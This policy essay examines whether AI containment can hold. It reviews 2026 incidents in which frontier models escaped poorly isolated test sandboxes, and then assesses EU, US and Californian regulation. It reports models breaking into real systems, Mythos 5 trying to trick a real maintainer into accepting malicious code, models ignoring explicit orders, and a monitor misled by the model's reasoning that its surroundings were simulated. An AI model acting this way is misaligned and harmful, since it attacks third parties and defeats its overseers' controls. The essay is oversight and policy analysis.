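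Between July 25 and July 28, models went beyond the limits of the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

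In the institute's exercise, Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions aimed at real people or organisations, successfully or not, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, which counted only unauthorised access to real systems. The institute's exercise was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look unsolvable by legitimate means. Still, one in five is the better guide to what this model might do when it has real internet access and its task is going badly.

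The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of July 28. The team running the test began reviewing it within minutes, and every run had stopped within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because the exercise had no monitoring of its own.

UK AISI writes that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is harder to excuse because the institute already used finer network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, where models had the most practice in attacking things, and because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came four days before the first of these actions. The announcement was partly about what models do to real companies once they are online, and Anthropic stopped its own tests within two days because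 of it. UK AISI may have thought that a story about a model escaping a sealed sandbox had no bearing on a test where access was allowed.

### Whether error does the work of indifference

Anthropic and the institute believed that their models might be dangerous and had a fair number of the habits of a good safety culture, but both ran a powerful model without a working box. Nobody at either place is known to have dismissed a colleague's warning, as executives at OpenAI allegedly did. Their mistakes were ordinary ones that people make in every line of work. Anthropic trusted a setting that it had not checked, and the institute kept an old decision for too long.

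Error is therefore enough to support the argument that boxing will fail, even if developers are not indifferent. It also extends the argument to more developers, since any of them can make mistakes. In Barrett and Baum's formula, error increases the first term, the chance that a project uses no box, even among projects that fully intend to use one.

Indifference still affects how long the box stays open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each leave a connection open once every two years. If one finds the fault within a month and the other takes a year, their boxes are open about 4% and 50% of the time. At the same rate, Anthropic's box would be open about 29% of the time, since about seven months passed between the first known break-in and its discovery. That is poor for a company that cares. But caring did lead Anthropic to search as soon as it had a reason to, and a truly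 indifferent company might never have looked.

That difference matters a lot as long as people can still repair the damage from a lapse. It would help very little against a hostile superintelligence, which might need only a month to do damage that people couldn't repair.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On September 26 the news site Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which reported a much larger number. According to its unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic.

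The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and conduct as different as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website and setting up a message board, so they are not all comparable to the Hugging Face case. Some come from deliberate stress tests, in which a company tries to make its model misbehave to find out whether it will. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone, but some happened outside testing, and the sources expected the total to grow.

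The number of incidents depends a lot on the amount of testing. Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many incidents. Mills cites Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not pass any other way. At that rate, it takes about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 incidents. At a rate of one in 23,500, it would take about 235 million. Most of the incidents under investigation are therefore probably much milder, or more provoked, than the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July.

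For boxing, the count matters mainly as a measure of how often models try to get past their restrictions. Even a very good box that stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts would let through about 20 out of 20,000. A developer can lower that number by improving the box, by training models to make fewer attempts, or by running fewer tests, though with fewer tests it would learn less about the model.

### Laboratories that have to report their accidents

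Outsiders can't check the figure Mills reported, and it isn't based on an agreed definition of an incident. Biologists who work with dangerous germs have had this problem for longer and have partly solved it. In the United States, laboratories that hold listed dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, accept inspections and report every release. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 639 releases in the reports for 2004 to 2010, about 90 a year. "Release" is defined broadly and includes a spill that might have exposed one worker. Eleven releases led to an infection, but nobody died or passed the disease on.

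Errors still happen, with ninety releases a year. This figure is available because reporting is compulsory, and the records show that fewer than 2% of the reported accidents made anyone ill.

Licensing can also fail more seriously. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a licensed high-containment site in southern England, and infected livestock on nearby farms. An official review led by the biologist Brian Spratt (2007) found that people had worried about the site's old drains for years, and that the organisations involved had discussed replacing them but had not found the money. As often happens, several parties were involved with a known weakness and nobody was quite in charge of it. The outbreak reached eight farms, compared with about 2,000 in the 2001 outbreak, which did not start in a laboratory. Vets and a ban on moving livestock did much to contain it, but it also helped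 that investigators already knew which sites held the virus.

AI testing has much less regulation of this kind. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a licence to run a frontier model in a hacking test, and it is unclear whether European law covers such tests. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wants to help industry develop standards. The public knows about Anthropic's four incidents because Anthropic searched for them and then chose to publish.

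The comparison with biological containment makes AI containment look easier than it is in one respect. A model trying to finish a task sometimes searches for a way out, which a virus doesn't do. Rules that limit biological accidents to a few infections a year might therefore work less well for AI.

### How cheap the fixes were

The most hopeful reading of these incidents is that they came from ordinary faults with ordinary remedies. An engineer can find out in minutes whether a machine reaches the internet. Anthropic suggested in July that some solutions might be simple, and that clear instructions about what was off limits would probably have kept Claude offline. Mills found security researchers who agreed that simple fixes would prevent some of what went wrong at Hugging Face. In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which includes steps a careful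 security team would take anyway, such as limiting what a model may access and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

This reading is largely right for Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended, and checking that a machine is offline takes almost no effort.

Clearer instructions are the easiest fix but look less dependable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the institute's worst case in simulation and added statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They had put the order in a summary of the model's earlier work, and it might have had more effect in the original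 instructions. Even so, 12% is a high rate of disobedience, and the Australian guidance likewise cautions against relying on prompts alone.

Over the following month, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, and it moved its riskiest test environments to stronger isolation. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Outside testers using unreleased models that have reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to verifying that a sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, having the model probe for weaknesses first, and confirming that the task can be solved. The institute suspended its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most of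 its evaluation work only around October 1, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had also scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for unnoticed cases of similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Some of this spending went on problems that a simple check would have missed. Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, on incidents the company had already found. The monitor missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's reasoning included a long argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor based its verdict on that argument. The live monitor caught such behaviour reliably.

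The fixes were just as easy in January, which weakens the reply that easy fixes solve the problem. Checking one connection takes minutes, but somebody has to remember to check every connection in every environment, including environments that another company built, and to check them again after each change. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests in August, when everyone involved was presumably paying close attention, it found several more misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. None of those had led to a break-in on an outside system.

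## The EU AI Act: can a regulator make a developer keep a system contained?

According to the argument from weak regulation, governments will not manage to keep powerful AI systems boxed. The European Union's AI Act is a good test because it is the strongest general AI law in force and it applies to the companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026. If the Act cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic keep a model contained, weaker laws will hardly do better.

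The Act has no rule requiring developers to run dangerous models in a box. (Its "regulatory sandboxes" are schemes in which companies try out products under official supervision, and are unrelated to isolating a model.) Any duty to contain a model has to follow from broader duties about risk, security and accidents.

### Risk, security and accidents

These duties fall on the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate the models, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security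 requests*.

The Act's duty to assess risk comes closest to requiring containment. The Act states this duty broadly, and the detail is in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that signatories undertake to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to continue developing it only if they find those risks acceptable. Taken literally, that would oblige a company to stop work on a model it could not safely contain. But the company largely decides what counts as acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies' own criteria still partly define compliance and safety, and that companies need not disclose choices such as when to stop testing.

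The AI Act's cybersecurity duty is mainly about keeping intruders away from a model, not keeping the model contained. A company could guard its model against thieves and still test it on a machine left connected to the internet. The European Commission, the EU's executive, seems to read the duty more widely. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's first formal questions to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

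Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

The Act is less clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which came to light later. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and said the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. AI companies therefore have much more room to decide what to report than American laboratories, which must report every release of a dangerous germ.

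### What a breach would cost

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone who neglected them, as Tech Policy Press noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 93 of the Act also lets it restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the provider withdraw it.

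OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). On that figure, the largest possible fine would be:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so for a company growing this fast the true maximum would be lower. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, it is about 11 days' revenue.

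Whether that would stop a company from cutting corners depends on how much time the corners would save. Suppose a new model adds 10% to OpenAI's revenue, or about $13.7 million a day. Releasing it two weeks early would bring in about $190 million, roughly an eighth of the maximum fine. Releasing it four months early would bring in about $1.7 billion, which is more than the fine. Few containment measures take four months, so the fine looks large enough on paper. But a company would also consider its chance of getting away with it. If it thought the chance of a maximum fine was below about one in eight, skipping two weeks of precautions would still pay. (These sums treat revenue as profit, which exaggerates the gain from an early release, but they also leave out customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival.)

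The €15 million alternative matters for the start-ups that worried Sotala, because one with a turnover of €5 million could face a fine three times that size.

Losing the European market would hurt a large company more than a fine. If Europe provided a fifth of OpenAI's revenue (an invented share) and the Commission had all its models withdrawn, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. However, the power to withdraw models is no use against one that was never on sale, like the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

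### The exemption for research before release

The Act is weakest before release, when containment matters most. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the tests in which models broke into other organisations.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models arguably do not apply until a model is on the market, however dangerous it is. The Act covers companies that place such models on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. One of the Act's recitals, which guide judges but do not bind them, adds that the duties should apply once a model is on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site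 Huxiu, puts these provisions together and describes the result as a structural gap.

Lawyers who think the Act covers unreleased models can point to Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The code of practice also covers development before a model reaches the market. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training. If so, a company that intends to sell a model already has these duties while testing it.

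A separate argument is that the Act can cover internal deployment, when a developer uses an unreleased model for its own work. Pistillo cites a recital that counts a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use. A coding assistant that only OpenAI's staff could use might therefore bring the model inside it under the Act, at least if some of those staff worked in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. But Pistillo accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, probably remains exempt.

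The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about AI in healthcare, explains that the phrase refers to temporary trials with human participants and prior official approval. The Act doesn't define real-world conditions in general, so a lawyer could argue that a model inside another company's servers was being tested in them. That argument would be weak, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had planned a trial on outsiders.

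These arguments give different results for the two models in the OpenAI incident. GPT-5.6 Sol became a public product, so the argument from a model's whole life covers its pre-release tests. The exemption probably protects the research prototype, unless OpenAI's staff had used it for work other than tests. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) similarly notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the incident.

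OpenAI could also try a different exemption, for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers it narrow, because research aimed at better products does not qualify. Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law to work out where the line falls. That law is lenient towards research done at laboratory scale and under controlled conditions, probably in part because controlled conditions limit the damage from an accident. This counts against extending the exemption to a badly contained test.

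On the text alone, the companies probably have the better case for a pure research model used only in tests, and the Commission has the better case for a model on its way to market. Most frontier models are on their way to market, so the Commission's reading would apply widely. But a permanently boxed model would never go on sale, so a developer that kept its most dangerous system in-house, as the advocates of boxing want, might escape the one law that could make it keep that system contained.

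### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission may soon have to choose a reading. It was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by August 1, the day before its powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first test of the new rules. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On October 9 the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

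On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open before the end of the month. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU.

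Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The offence would then presumably be how the company prepared for the test, regardless of what the model went on to do. Blaming the preparation is sensible, given that Anthropic and OpenAI both ran tests without live monitoring that they could have had. But this approach works only if the duty to assess risk already applied at that stage, which depends on the same disputed reading.

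Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that it did but that future incidents might not qualify. Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required a report. For now, companies have a reason to cooperate because they don't know how a court would rule. If the Commission brought a case and lost, the next company whose test went wrong could lawfully choose not to report it.

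### Seeing inside the companies

Even if the Commission wins the argument about research, it still has to find out what goes on in a laboratory. It can demand documents and test a model itself, but testing a model reveals little about the people who run it. An official evaluation in June might have found that OpenAI's models were very good at hacking, which OpenAI knew, but it would not have revealed that staff had received an alarm and let the run continue.

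The best reply is to put outsiders inside the companies. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed that the EU place official safety teams in frontier laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have started a voluntary version. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

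An outside evaluator based at OpenAI might well have heard in June that a test was going wrong, or met the employees who were worried about monitoring, but that would depend on the agreed scope. Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluator would have had no mandate to ask about safeguards.

The comparison with banks also leaves out that people in banks listen to examiners because the examiners work for a government that can punish the bank. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot order anyone to stop a test. Hungary's official teams would have the Commission's powers behind them, and a company could not choose a friendlier team. They would answer the objection that regulators can't see inside much better, but so far they are only a proposal.

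### Staff, delay and distance

The AI Office is small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, by Huxiu's count, so the office had little more than one safety specialist for each. The Commission is recruiting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It could also rely more on outside evaluators, but qualified ones are scarce and have no agreed methods, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*.

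A regulator's lack of expertise matters less for containment than for most questions about AI. An inspector can check whether a test machine can reach the internet, whether anyone is watching the run, and who has the authority to stop it, without understanding how the model works. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute was of this kind. An inspector would need technical skill to find the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's models used, but OpenAI's own engineers had not found them either.

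Delay is a more serious problem. The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before the Commission's powers began, and nearly five months later the Commission had yet to open a formal case. A fine cannot undo a break-in, but like most legal penalties, it can still deter those who expect to pay it. Reports can also prevent the next accident. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. A duty to report makes such warnings less dependent on goodwill, provided that the AI Office passes them on.

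None of this would help with a system whose first escape did irreparable harm. To prevent that, a regulator would have to inspect the box before anyone switched the system on, much as governments license laboratories that hold dangerous viruses. The Act does not require a developer to get a licence before testing a model. The Commission could partly fill this gap by using its power to demand documents early, but it would have to know which tests to ask about.

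The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so the objection that European law cannot reach American developers is the weakest. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests, and OpenAI had explained in July how its safety work follows the EU's code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Pistillo argues that the Act might even cover a system that a foreign company runs only in its own country, if the company's staff in the EU use the system's output.

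The Act does not apply to a developer that neither sells its AI in Europe nor uses it there, or to systems that are exclusively for military or national security purposes. A company willing to go without European customers, or a government with a secret project, could run a powerful model without a box and break no European law. Only the developer's own government could then make it use one.

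## The United States: what government has done to stop, restrict or push releases

Most frontier developers are American, so American authorities are the best placed to make them keep a system boxed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department forced the company to cut off access. Two months before the release, Anthropic had held back an earlier model of the same class because of its hacking ability.

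### Eighteen days under export controls

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

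The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. On June 26 Commerce allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

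The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replies that the weakness was minor. It tested a range of older and rival models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and all of them could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report.

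If that comparison is right, the recall took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic also writes that the Commerce Department's own AI testers found the safeguards extremely strong, both before and after Anthropic improved them. The government has not published an assessment supporting its side. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026), but he gave few details.

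The case is very good evidence that a state can pull a system back. After one letter, Anthropic took just an evening to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users, even though it disagreed. This was possible because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, which would not be true of an open-weight model.

The timing of the government's action is much less encouraging. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in the safeguards, so officials could have objected while the model was still restricted, but they acted only after the public had it. Three days of public access is tolerable for a model that helps people find software flaws, but would not be for a system that could do irreparable harm as soon as somebody let it out.

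### What export law can and cannot reach

Commerce acted under export law because Congress had given no agency a general power to block an AI release. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Commerce's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

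The legal difficulty is whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the government already had that power.

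Commerce could answer that customers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical of this argument because the rules do not treat a potential transfer of technology as a release. It also notes that one provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought it plausible that Commerce had the authority. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

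A larger problem for boxing is that export controls, even if used lawfully here, limit who may receive a technology and do not govern how a developer contains it. Under the June order, Anthropic's American staff could have gone on running Fable 5 in any sandbox or none. Rozenshtein warned that the foreign staff it excluded might have included people needed to fix the safeguards.

The order also dealt with a danger that an outside company had reported. Officials spent those weeks in June negotiating about misuse by customers. Neither the government nor Anthropic yet knew that Claude had broken into real systems during badly isolated tests in January and April, although Anthropic already had the evidence in its files.

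### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. It tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The section on releases states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

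The 30-day period was a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Any such period gives officials time to test a model while few people can use it, which fits the idea that a box only has to contain a model temporarily. But a developer can decline to take part, and a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving the people overseeing it might never qualify.

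The same order also commits the government to seeing that the "best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. This is sensible in that defenders benefit from having such tools first if attackers will soon have similar ones. But it means the officials who might ask a developer to wait also have instructions to get the model into use.

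The scheme is less voluntary than it looks after the Fable 5 episode. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. On the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first.

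The Commerce Department attached conditions when it lifted export controls on Anthropic's models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Through a private letter, Commerce thus got one company to agree to much of what a licensing law might have required of all of them. Anthropic's published commitments do not cover how it contains a model during tests.

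House committee members from both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said the letter did not require the review by other departments that an ordinary licence gets, and doubted that more regulation would mean more security. His method is fast, and officials can use it against a danger that lawmakers did not foresee. But a developer can't prepare for a standard it has never seen, and an official can use the same method to punish a company the government dislikes.

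### California's law and the efforts to override it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

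The Act doesn't require companies to box a model. The closest requirement is that the company explain in the plan how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk. These duties can apply before a company sells a model, so SB 53 avoids some of the trouble with Europe's research exemption.

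A company must also follow its own plan. If it promises to monitor every hacking test and then fails to, California can fine it, so the plan could become an enforceable promise of containment. But the company writes the plan itself, and can reduce its risk of a fine by promising very little.

The fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and with OpenAI's revenue running at about $50 billion a year, that comes to:

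$1 million ÷ ($50 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes) ≈ 10.5 minutes of revenue

The European maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue. A company found to have broken California's law would probably worry more about its reputation and lawsuits than about the fine.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could fairly argue that it did not have to report it. New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect in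 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in December 2025, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. A Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

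A Senate proposal would go much further, both in removing rules and in adding them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to override state laws but also to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

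Such a law would supply much of what the Fable 5 order lacked. An official could act before release, under a known standard, with a judge to check for abuse. The law would also address the pressure to release more directly than any measure now in force. It would do less about carelessness, since a company forbidden to release a model could still test it in an insecure sandbox. If the law also displaced SB 53, it might remove the duty to plan for risks from internal use without replacing it.

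The prospects for federal regulation are hard to judge. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. President Trump can still veto a bill, and he boasted in his June order of removing rules on AI.

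### Subpoenas and a lawsuit to stop development

State attorneys general can investigate whether or not Congress acts. By August 4, fifteen of them had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general then did the same as part of a wider inquiry into security risks from OpenAI's models (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

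The Delaware subpoena could matter more than its size suggests, because the state's justice department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) connects the two events. The department has a continuing interest in how OpenAI governs itself, so it has more reason than most to ask which executives knew about poor monitoring and what they did about it.

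Unlike the investigators OpenAI invited in, an attorney general can demand the company's emails, which might show why staff let the test continue on June 27.

However, enforcement after the event may discourage developers from keeping records. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is about how researchers report ways around a model's safeguards, but it cites a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid writing down risks because the record could later help prove negligence. A company that feared subpoenas might likewise run fewer monitors or keep fewer logs. Rules requiring these records would reduce that temptation, because omitting or destroying them would itself be an offence.

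On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that their own technology could threaten humanity.

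Those warnings are awkward for the defendants, but the suit seems unlikely to succeed. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and a possible future catastrophe does not qualify. A judge would also have to decide, without guidance from a statute, which models are too advanced and how long the halt should last. The suit could still be useful if it got far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents.

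### The Pentagon as a customer

The government also buys AI, and has objected to a developer's limits on its use. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

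In August, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's related supply chain risk designation, which was made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

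The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or disable its tools in the middle of an operation. But a developer also needs continuing control over its model to be able to recall it. Commerce relied on that control in June, when it had Anthropic shut off Fable 5. A company that wants military contracts might now decide to give up some of this control.

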